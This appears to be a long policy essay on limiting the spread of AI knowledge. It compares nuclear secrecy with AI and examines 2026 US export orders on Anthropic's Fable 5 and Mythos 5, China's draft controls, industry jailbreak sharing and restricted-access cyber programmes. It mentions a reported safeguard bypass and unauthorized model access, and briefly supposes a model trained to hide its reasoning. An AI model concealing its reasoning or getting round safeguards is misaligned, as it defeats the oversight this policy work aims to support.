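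MacKenzie and Spinardi draw part of their evidence from the first bomb project. Its physicists expected that producing the fissile material would be hard and that turning it into a bomb would be simple. In a summary of their argument published in The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi recall that Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because the work there would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand people, many of them for engineering tasks that the physicists had underestimated.

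Clearer evidence comes from a case outside weapons work, in which no government was guarding the method and nobody lacked a rare material. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, studied a Russian measurement of how long a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating. Western laboratories did not successfully repeat it until 1999, about 20 years later. Collins attributes at least some of the delay to skills that had not passed between the groups.

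The effect of tacit knowledge is harder to isolate in the nuclear cases because the programmes differed in so many other ways. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, gives a partial list of what a country needs, including processing plants, computing power, money and institutions able to manage a large construction project. Britain had people who had worked at Los Alamos, while the Soviet Union had a stolen description of the bomb and no such people, but this was not the only difference between their programmes.

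| | Britain | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Start of full effort | January 1947 | August 1945 |
| First test | October 1952 | August 1949 |
| Time taken | 5 years 9 months | 4 years |
| Main knowledge from Los Alamos | Returning scientists | Spies' reports |

The comparison suggests that resources mattered more than knowledge from either documents or people, since the Soviet Union put far more labour and money into its plants, and both countries had to wait for their plutonium. The figures seem to favour the documents, but the difference in resources makes them poor evidence of which form of knowledge mattered more.

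An American experiment is a reason not to overstate the importance of tacit knowledge. Between 1964 and 1967, the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources. They produced a design for a plutonium weapon that experts judged workable. But they never had to build it, and tasks such as casting plutonium or balancing a centrifuge rotor involve problems that do not appear on paper.

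MacKenzie and Spinardi's conclusion holds in a modest form. Documents alone did not give any country a bomb, and they were most useful to countries that had skilled engineers or could hire them. The shortage of skill delayed Pakistan and contributed to Libya's failure, but it did not stop a determined and well-funded government.

### How far the comparison reaches AI

The nuclear record is encouraging for anyone who wants to restrict knowledge, because recipients of a leaked design still faced years of work, mostly because fissile material was hard to obtain. The Nagasaki bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium, and someone who stole the plans couldn't build a working copy until they had made or bought a similar amount.

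AI has no such material. The nearest equivalent is computing power, but controlling it gives much less protection. Companies sell millions of chips for ordinary uses, and customers can rent them over a network. Better methods also reduce the computing power needed for a given result, by half about every eight months on the estimate given earlier. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb has never fallen nearly that fast. A rival short of chips can wait for better methods or use stolen methods, whereas a government with no plutonium could not make up for it with a cleverer design.

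The need for tacit knowledge protects some forms of AI knowledge better than others. A training method, like a centrifuge drawing, requires people who can tell why a run is failing and adapt the method to different machines, so a weak laboratory may get as little from it as Libya did from its crates of parts. Model weights have no good nuclear equivalent. They are already the product of the engineers' skill, so whoever copies the file can use them without having that skill. Unlike a stolen bomb, which can explode only once, stolen weights can be copied without limit, and the thief needs only chips to run them.

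Someone who steals a model's weights still doesn't learn how to train the next model. A government whose best weights are stolen may therefore keep some lead in training, even though it has lost its lead in what that model can do. This advantage will shrink if models become good enough at AI research to supply the missing skill. Nuclear history offers no guide to that, because a centrifuge can't supply the skill needed to build another.

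The 1958 rule applies better to AI. The company that has halved its training costs would lose little by sharing its method with a friendly laboratory that has almost developed it independently, and it could gain help in return. It would lose more by sharing with a laboratory in Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone. As in 1958, though, the rule would reward racing to catch up.

When the United States cut Britain off in 1946, Britain had no other country to turn to and so had to build its own bomb. A government that loses access to American models today can download an open-weight one from China within hours. That model would be weaker, but the government might come to depend on China, the rival the United States most wants to stay ahead of. This makes it riskier to deny friendly countries the use of a model. It weakens the case for withholding weights or training methods less, since those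 countries can use a model through an API without receiving either.

The French episode is relevant to conversations between engineers, because hearing that a promising approach failed can save a laboratory an expensive training run. A confidentiality agreement that covers only files would not prevent this. The company's outside testers do need some answers, such as whether training rewarded the model for concealing its reasoning. Questions about which of two data mixtures worked better are riskier, because a one-word answer would reveal which to use. The company should decide before meetings which subjects its staff may answer questions on, and have them keep a record of their answers, which Washington apparently did not have in the French case.

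AI safety methods may also resemble either the early locks or the later ones. Telling a rival that it should require two people to approve any change to a model's safeguards is like McNaughton's speech, because the idea is useful without the owner's code. Software that monitors a model's internal workings is closer to the later locks. It may have to fit the model so closely that the owner might be unable to explain it without describing the model. The recipient would also have reason to search the software for a hidden way in.

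## Putting the restriction into law: American and Chinese export controls

A company's decision about whom to trust binds only the company and the partners that sign its terms. A government needs a law to make every company withhold the same knowledge from the same people, and the United States and China have both used export law. Legislators wrote export law mainly for goods. Because people can share knowledge and still keep it, officials and courts have had to decide what counts as exporting it.

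### How American export law treats knowledge

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the US Commerce Department control dual-use (civilian and military) items. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through the Export Administration Regulations. Cremean (2025) explains in *AI Export Controls* that BIS can put an item on a control list, or can require a licence for an unlisted item because of who will use it or for what purpose.

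The regulations cover "technology" as well as goods and software. The Act defines technology as information necessary for the development, production or use of another item. A drawing of a controlled machine tool is controlled because people need it to make the tool. The company that has halved its training costs holds technology for developing language models, but the list has no entry for language models. It could therefore send its method to a laboratory in most countries without a licence, unless the recipient or the intended use was restricted.

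Knowledge can also count as exported without leaving the country. Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. US citizens and lawful permanent residents are not foreign persons, so the rule covers a French citizen on a work visa but not a Chinese citizen with a green card. Because only the latest citizenship counts, the rule would have treated Klaus Fuchs, the German-born spy at Los Alamos, as British.

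A "release" has to reveal the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which BIS said that glimpsing an item, or merely being able to access it, may not count as a release. The deemed-export rule also doesn't cover object code, the version of a program that a computer runs and people can't easily read.

Two exclusions exempt much AI research from the regulations. One covers published information, meaning material that anyone may obtain and pass on. Sending a manuscript to a foreign editor or reviewer counts as publishing it if the author intends it to be made public, so an American author would not need the kind of permit that the Dutch government demanded for the bird flu paper.

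The other exclusion covers fundamental research. This is research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results the field ordinarily shares, and for which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for commercial or national-security reasons. The exclusion lets a university group teach foreign students a training method it plans to publish, but it doesn't cover a company that keeps the same method secret.

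An owner can publish an unclassified method without a licence, but may need one to explain a controlled method privately to a foreign engineer. Export law therefore helps a government limit private sharing but does little to stop an owner from making the knowledge public.

### Bernstein and the limits on controlling publication

In the 1990s the US government tried to control the publication of strong encryption software, which it classed as a munition. In 1993 the State Department told Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, that he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. He sued in 1995, in the case commonly known as *Bernstein v. United States*. The department then conceded that his paper about the program was not controlled, but it still required a licence for the source code.

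A district judge held in 1996 that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution. In May 1999 a panel of the federal appeal court for the western states agreed with Bernstein by two votes to one. The majority objected that licensing officials had almost unlimited discretion, no firm deadline and no prompt review by a court, so they could stop an author from publishing by not making a decision.

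The ruling is famous, but its legal force is limited because the appeal court withdrew it a few months later so that a larger panel could rehear the case. In January 2000 the government let people post encryption source code online if they told officials where it was. The larger panel never ruled, and a district judge dismissed the rest of the case in 2003. As with *The Progressive* and Fouchier's licence, the government gave way before a higher court could settle the main question.

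The controls had also become hard to take seriously, because anyone could export source code printed in a book but needed a licence to export the same text on a disk. In 1997 supporters of the encryption program PGP shipped its code to Europe as printed books, and volunteers scanned the pages and rebuilt the working program.

How far *Bernstein* would protect AI knowledge depends on the form that knowledge takes. The panel based its ruling on the fact that cryptographers read and write source code to exchange ideas, and it did not extend the ruling to object code. A paper about a training method therefore has the strongest claim to protection, and training code has a good one. Nobody reads model weights for their meaning, which makes them more like object code, although no court has settled the point. PGP's supporters exported its source code as a printed book, but that would not work for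 weights, because a model with a trillion parameters would fill 200 million pages at 5,000 numbers to a page.

### The rule on model weights

The Biden administration put AI model weights on the export control list in January 2025. Its AI Diffusion Rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least $10^{26}$ operations, with exceptions for companies from close allies. The rule did not cover weights that anyone could download.

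Sources disagree about when the rule ended. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) says President Trump rescinded it as soon as he returned to office, while the Harvard Law Review dates the rescission to May 2025. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) refers to a policy of not enforcing it. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, but the text stayed in the regulations. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a new rule formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026 and removed the entry for weights.

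### The order of June 2026

Thirteen months after announcing that retreat, the Commerce Department imposed a much broader control on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released both on 9 June 2026, and they share the same underlying model. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity.

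Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of it. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, said that the finding made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. A senior official told Fox Business that the company's response had been reckless (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that it had turned up only a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known.

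On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 pm, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. According to the text quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), the company now needed a licence to export or transfer either model to any country or to any "foreign person", wherever located. The requirement included deemed exports, so it applied to Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States. Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* reports that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply.

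Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, by which BIS privately tells a particular company that it needs a licence, with immediate effect. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop chip companies supplying particular Chinese customers. BIS had never before used one to shut out all foreigners.

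The order left Americans free to use the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that night. Its other models stayed available.

A second letter on 26 June lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The restrictions on Fable 5 did not change, so for a few days selected users could use the less protected version of the model while Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards, remained unavailable to the public.

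The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new filter. According to the company's post on the episode, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the filter blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. It also blocks more harmless programming requests. Anthropic promised the government early access to its most capable future models, prompt notice of serious bypasses, and computing power for testing.

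It is doubtful that the order kept anything from anyone. Anthropic tested other models and found that less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. For the one vulnerability that Fable 5 had shown how to exploit, all the models tested could produce the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. If those findings are right, the order denied a foreign intelligence service nothing that it couldn't get elsewhere. But Anthropic had an interest in the result, and it tested only the reported technique. It had said at the launch that someone would probably eventually find a bypass for a wide range of dangerous abilities. The comparison would not have done much to reassure an official who was worried about that broader failure.

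### The legal grounds and the objections to them

The letter cited two powers. The 2018 Act allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security, and the regulations let BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

The restriction's worldwide reach is hard to reconcile with the power over military intelligence. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the models' reported skill at cyberattacks gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but they know of no precedent for using a rule about particular countries to require a licence for a customer in Canada or Japan.

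A more basic objection is that using a model is not an export. A customer who sends Fable 5 a question gets an answer but never sees the weights or source code. BIS issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 advising that remote use of software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the law did not already cover it.

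The government could respond in two ways. First, it could argue that distillation makes access equivalent to release, since a rival can train its own model on the replies. The Harvard Law Review essay counters that a skilled programmer can also reconstruct source code from object code, with difficulty, yet the regulations still exclude object code from deemed exports. Second, the government could argue that an answer explaining how to build a cyber weapon is itself technology, because it is information needed to develop a controlled item. Rozenshtein finds this arguable. But it would justify blocking only particular answers, and Lutnick's letter covered the whole model, including ordinary uses such as help with cooking and tax returns.

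The order had a stronger legal basis when applied to Anthropic's own engineers, because anyone who works directly with the weights has access to the technology itself. Rozenshtein points out the awkward result that the legal basis was strongest for people who might have been needed to fix the fault.

The Harvard Law Review also suggests that Anthropic might have used the exclusion for published information, since Fable 5 was widely available for public use. This fits poorly with the argument about access, because if users never received the model, Anthropic had not published it.

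Officials have some advantages in court. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) presents the argument for the order that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that a frontier model is exactly the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. Cremean finds that courts usually uphold agencies' decisions on exports. The 2018 Act also exempts most decisions under it from the statute that people ordinarily use to challenge federal agencies, so a challenger must show that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution.

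One customer, Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports the company's claims that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the order went beyond the 2018 Act. Legion also argued that the model's answers are "informational materials", which Congress has protected from sanctions. That protection is in a different statute from the one Lutnick relied on.

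No ruling on Legion's claims was publicly known by early December 2026, and there may never be one, because the government could argue that the case has become pointless. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas' *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (2023) describes a suit over computer files for 3-D printed guns in which government lawyers made that argument after the State Department stopped regulating the files.

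BIS has since claimed power over remote access in a published rule, but only for chips. The rule of November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that rents large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes this as a departure from earlier guidance that providing computing capacity is not an export. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule applies when someone uses the chips remotely to train or supply models for such companies. Because BIS attached the requirement to exported hardware, the rule doesn't settle whether a conversation with a model running in the United States is an export.

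### China's draft of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies to the catalogue of those that exporters may not send abroad, or may send only with a licence. Twenty-three of the 40 concern AI. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) counts 6 of these for prohibition and 17 for licensing.

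Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists the proposed prohibitions, which include software that uses AI to write malicious code for attacks on critical systems, and AI agents built for the most sensitive government and defence settings. They also include large models trained on "core data", China's most protected class of information, if their developers offer them as a service.

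Exporters would need a licence for the core technology of the most advanced models. This means the weights, the source code, the design of the network and the methods for making training more efficient. The compute-saving method in the running example would therefore need a licence if a Chinese company had used it in a covered model. A model is covered if it meets any one of these tests:

- its developer used at least $10^{26}$ operations to train it;
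- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on a public evaluation of, for example, its performance, usage or safety.

The first two tests catch different models. A common estimate of the operations needed for training is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters that process each token and $D$ is the number of tokens. In a mixture of experts, most parameters are idle at any moment. Suppose a model has 2 trillion parameters, uses 60 billion of them for each token, and trains on 40 trillion tokens. Training it takes about $1.4\times10^{25}$ operations, a seventh of the threshold for computing power, yet it meets the threshold for size. A model that used all 2 trillion parameters for every token would need $4.8\times10^{26}$.

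Chinese developers are short of chips and favour the first design, so for now the size test matters more. ChinaTalk (2026) reported on 20 October that no released Chinese model was thought to have reached $10^{26}$ operations, and that the largest training runs had used about a fifth of that. Four models had more than 2 trillion parameters, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. A developer could stay under the size limit by building a slightly smaller model. The top-ten test is harder to plan for, because the draft doesn't specify whose ranking counts and a high rank on one narrow measure may be enough.

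Under a separate test, models trained on "important data", a class below core data, would need a licence unless such data made up 0.1 per cent or less of the training data and the developer met several other conditions. Data that the public can lawfully obtain doesn't count. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) presents this test and the one for size as a single test, but Akin lists them separately.

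The ministries would still allow ordinary use of a restricted model. Greenberg Traurig's *China’s Proposed Biopharma And AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) explains that a foreign customer could use one through an API, an app or a website, or run a "lightweight" version on a personal device. Installing the full model on servers abroad would need a licence, although a developer using its own overseas cloud might get the licence automatically.

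The draft also excludes technology that is already public, including existing open-weight models and published papers, but not the first release of a new model. A Chinese developer that wanted to publish the weights of a covered model would need approval. The ministries say this could be automatic but have not yet said who would qualify. American law has no such step. The approval requirement would give Beijing a way to slow open releases later without changing the catalogue again.

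All of this was still a proposal in early December. The consultation closed on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, describes no final rule. Since 16 October, however, anyone exporting a listed technology has had to register with the Ministry of Commerce first, and this duty also covers exports that had already begun. Registration lets officials see who is sending what abroad while they decide what to restrict, but it is not a licence.

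Companies must register when they sell a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or pass control of it to a foreign owner. ChinaTalk traces the foreign-ownership requirement to the case of Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents and had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, but the companies had to reverse the deal after Chinese authorities reviewed it on security grounds. Under the draft, officials could use export law to stop a similar sale, even if the company had moved its headquarters to Singapore.

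The Ministry of Commerce says it wants to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. *China's dynamic adjustments to its tech export management*, a commentary in the state-owned Global Times, focuses more on American investors who press Chinese start-ups to leave the country. The draft's details fit that economic motive better. The ban on exporting tools that write malicious code may well prevent misuse, but the rule that restricts private sales of weights, while offering automatic approval for releasing them publicly, is better suited to keeping companies and their methods in Chinese hands.

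### Four cases under three sets of rules

The table applies the rules to four common situations. The middle column describes the June order before the exemption of 26 June, and the last column shows the rules for a restricted model if the Chinese draft takes effect unchanged.

| Case | Ordinary US rules | US order of 12 June 2026 | Chinese draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign engineer at the developer reads its training code | A deemed export if it happens in the United States, but a licence is needed only if the code is controlled for the engineer's country | Not clearly covered, since the letter named the models; the engineer could not use the models themselves | Licence needed to send the code abroad; reading it inside China is not clearly an export |
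| A customer abroad uses the model through an API | Not an export under past BIS opinions, though a particular answer might be controlled | Licence needed | No licence needed |
| A researcher publishes a paper on the training method | Outside the regulations | Not covered | Excluded once public; first publication of a covered method may need approval |
| A foreign company licenses the weights and runs them on its own servers | No list entry for weights since November 2026; licence needed only for restricted users, uses or countries | Licence needed | Licence needed, and registration already required |

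The American order and the Chinese draft treat API customers in almost opposite ways. The United States cut off use of a model whose weights had never left Anthropic's servers. China would protect a model's weights but let foreigners keep using the model. This would preserve the revenue and the developer's ability to cut off a customer, but it would also leave distillation possible.

Neither the American nor the Chinese government has a good rule for controlling what engineers know. The June letter did not mention training code or the tacit knowledge of the people who work on it.

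### What the controls gain and what they cost

The best argument for using law is that it can bind every developer in the country, so that none publishes what another withholds. The June order lacked this advantage because it applied to only one company. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyberattack capabilities.

A government can also act faster than a company that has customers to lose. If a flaw really did give a foreign intelligence service a cyber weapon, repairing it would be well worth the three weeks of disruption.

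The 2018 Act contains a fair test of when such benefits outweigh the drawbacks. When officials identify emerging technologies to control, they must consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would limit its spread. Cremean concludes that most controls on AI software would fail this test. Her paper came out before Fable 5 and is mainly about software that people can copy, so hosted models need separate treatment.

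R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there is something physical to track. That is largely true of published code and open weights. A hosted model, however, runs on the company's servers, which provide a physical control point, and Anthropic turned its model off worldwide within hours. The difficulty was telling users apart by nationality. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) notes that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect customers' nationality. A future order might therefore shut out fewer Americans, but a determined foreign agency could still borrow or buy an American's account.

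**Talent.** AI companies depend on foreign researchers, and a rule that kept them from the best models would slow the work it was meant to protect. If such a rule slowed a leading developer's research by a tenth for a year, the developer would lose about 1.2 months of progress. The rule would increase the developer's lead only if it delayed rivals by more than that. Before June, officials had considered barring foreign employees from frontier models, but they dropped the idea after companies objected, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026).

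Letting foreign staff see everything is also a risk, and a defender of the rule can point to Khan, who took centrifuge designs home from a Dutch subcontractor. That is a reason to check people, but nationality is a crude way of doing it. Fuchs would have passed a nationality check as a citizen of America's closest ally. Homeland Security Newswire proposes a published framework that would concentrate on the most sensitive work, such as handling weights, source code and unreleased models. It would also cover evaluations for weapons risks, in which a tester may draw controlled information out of a model. A presidential memorandum issued a week before the June letter had already directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to seek partnerships with AI companies, which could include help with vetting staff. For a company with a few dozen people working on a secret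 method, vetting them seems better than excluding every foreigner.

**Allies and lost markets.** A foreign hospital or bank that loses an American model overnight will hesitate to rely on one again. The American Conservative's *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* argues that cutting off such customers sends them to competitors, who use the extra business to improve and then keep it. The article accepts restrictions on rival governments and on clearly military uses, but it objects to limiting everyone else's access, which the June order did.

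The exemption of 26 June was a partial answer, but it favoured American organisations, and Anthropic was still negotiating access for foreign Glasswing partners when the controls ended. A better answer is to control weights and leave API access open to friendly countries, which is roughly what China's draft does. The draft may also slightly weaken the argument about lost markets, because a customer who switches from an American to a Chinese supplier could now find that Beijing has withheld the next model. Neither government can take back weights the customer has already downloaded.

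Much of the damage in June came from the order being secret, immediate and aimed at one company. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, wrote on LinkedIn that the episode showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking", CyberScoop reports. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, under a process set out in statute. Officials can fairly answer that a legislature may take years to write one and that a dangerous flaw needs action sooner. As a compromise, Mayer Brown's lawyers suggest that once BIS knows which abilities worry it, it could publish a temporary list entry describing them in technical terms. Every developer would then know before release whether its model needed a licence, and competing models with the same abilities would need one too.

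## How AI companies share research and model access with chosen parties

Companies, rather than governments, usually decide who may see unpublished AI research or use a restricted model. After the US government lifted its June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it went back to letting each company judge which customers were a security risk, according to the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. A company can share research findings within a closed group of developers, and it can let chosen users operate a model without telling them how it built the model.

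### The Frontier Model Forum's closed circle

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 all six signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information about the risks of their most advanced models. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* limits the exchange to three subjects:

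- weaknesses in models, such as poisoned training data or jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards);
- threats, such as groups that try to steal or manipulate a model;
- dangerous capabilities, such as skill at making biological weapons or attacking computer networks.

The agreement also restricts what members may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all meant to serve safety or security, such as testing models and training them to correct known safety gaps. The compute-saving method in the running example fits none of the three subjects, so the company could join the exchange and still keep its method secret.

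Limits on how shared information is used are hard to enforce inside a company. An engineer who reads how a competitor got the best performance from a model in a weapons test can't forget the technique when working on an ordinary product. Member companies therefore have reason to leave such details out of their warnings, even when including them would make the warnings more useful.

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the exchange to prepare test data and guidance on requests that could serve harmless or harmful ends. Two months later Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the same channel to detect Chinese competitors that used their models' answers to copy the models. OpenAI confirmed that it was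 taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*.

The Forum has not published the text of the agreement, how much information members exchanged, what each contributed, or any penalty for misuse. It says the first year brought "concrete safety and security improvements" but gives no example detailed enough for an outsider to check. Sharing is voluntary, so a member can stay silent about a flaw in its own model without the others knowing.

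The Forum has a reasonable argument for some of this secrecy. Companies will share less if telling a competitor about a near miss exposes them to a penalty or requires them to report it to a regulator. The law is also unclear. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, from June 2026, the Forum's director asked Congress for guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export law. A warning about an attacker is unlikely to harm competition, but an agreement among six companies to refuse the same customer would look more like a boycott. Export law matters because its exclusion for published information doesn't cover private exchanges.

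The group does not include xAI or any Chinese developer. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, beginning with other frontier AI companies. A developer with a small safety team may have more use for a collection of jailbreaks than Google does, but may also be worse at protecting the collection.

### Publication rules at Google DeepMind

University researchers don't see the findings that companies exchange privately, and in 2025 Google DeepMind, one of the most open laboratories, began to publish less. In April the Financial Times, citing seven current and former scientists, reported that DeepMind had made it harder to get papers approved. The scientists said the company wanted to protect its competitive edge (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). The changes included a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive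 papers about generative AI (Fortune, 2026).

Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports a claim that DeepMind held back papers showing Google's models performing poorly and papers exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's. This claim is more troubling than an embargo on a training method, which is ordinary commercial secrecy. Such papers might not help a competitor build a better model, and customers and regulators have an obvious interest in them.

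Critics of this secrecy argue that a safety finding kept inside one company protects only that company's models. Suppose a developer discovers that rewarding a model for tidy-looking reasoning teaches it to hide what it is doing. If the developer keeps this to itself, others may make the same mistake, outside researchers may spend months rediscovering it, and regulators won't know to ask about it. Even a six-month delay can do harm. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and released Mythos 5 in June, so a competitor working at that pace could release more than one model before it learned of the problem.

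DeepMind replied that it still shares a lot of research with academics, but acknowledged that its policy had changed, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*. The Financial Times also quoted a person close to the matter who denied that the company blocked papers on security flaws and said it published them after giving the affected developer a chance to fix the flaws. Anthropic has published several jailbreaks, and OpenAI publishes reports on how people misuse its models. The Forum has helped to alert researchers at other member companies to such work.

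Companies also have good reasons to withhold some safety work. Publishing a jailbreak is dangerous until developers have fixed it, a better way of supervising a model may also make models more capable, and writing up a minor result takes time from other research. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) describes a preliminary scheme for biology tests that sorts information into what the public should see, what only trusted experts should see and what the company should keep private. A company could sort its other safety findings in the same way. But neither misuse nor competition between methods justifies hiding the bare fact that a model failed a test.

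Secrecy may also cause a company to lose staff. Researchers at Zeki, which tracks the careers of AI specialists, told Fortune that DeepMind's rules may have made the company less attractive to people who want to publish. The evidence is weak. A quarter of those who left DeepMind over a year went to Anthropic, which also guards its methods, so money or the choice of projects may have mattered more.

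### Structured access

Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) set out the main alternative to releasing a model. Under structured access, the developer lets others use the model but keeps control of it. The developer restricts what people may do with the model and stops them from getting around those restrictions by altering it or working out how to rebuild it. Shevlane thought this worked best when the model ran on the developer's own servers, as it does with API access.

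This lets others use a capability without learning how to produce it, so the developer can serve even a competitor.

Shevlane's idea doesn't settle who should get access. A developer could give access to anyone with a credit card and block dangerous requests, or give access to only a few organisations and block much less. In spring 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both had models with strong cyberattack skills, and they made different choices about access.

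### Mythos Preview and its selected defenders

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Google, which develops competing models. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and offered participants up to $100 million in free use.

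The partners were to use the model for defensive work, such as searching their own code for flaws, and to share lessons with each other as far as they could. Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days. Anthropic said the partners had together found more than ten thousand serious flaws after one month.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet security requirements before it could start. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company looked for organisations where a successful attack on their code would be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's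 *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

Choosing recipients by how many people depend on their software makes sense, because one repair by a large supplier can protect all its customers. But it leaves out organisations that run old software and have few security staff. Meserole told Congress that small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government were particularly at risk. These operators benefit from Glasswing only if their suppliers fix the flaws and they install the updates. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need such tools. It also said checking and repairing flaws had become slower than finding them, so admitting more users in April might have added to the backlog of repairs without making much software safer.

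Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) says that a handful of people in a private online forum got into Mythos Preview without authorization on the day Anthropic announced it. According to Fortune (2026), one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used information from an earlier leak to guess where the model was. Bloomberg reported that they used the model regularly but not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that its own systems were affected. Meanwhile, the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, still had no access, according to Tech Brew (2026).

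As in the Khan case, the weak point was a supplier that was not among the chosen recipients. None of the selected partners appears to have caused the breach. The intruders never got the weights, so Anthropic could still cut off their access.

### OpenAI's tiers and Anthropic's later programme

OpenAI admitted many more people from the start. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, with automated identity checks for individuals and more permissive models for a few organisations. In April it announced further tiers. The highest would get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model it had trained further for security work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* explains that this model refuses fewer legitimate security requests and can analyse a compiled program without its source code. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals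 and hundreds of teams. According to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), the company was moving from restricting what its models could do towards checking who was using them.

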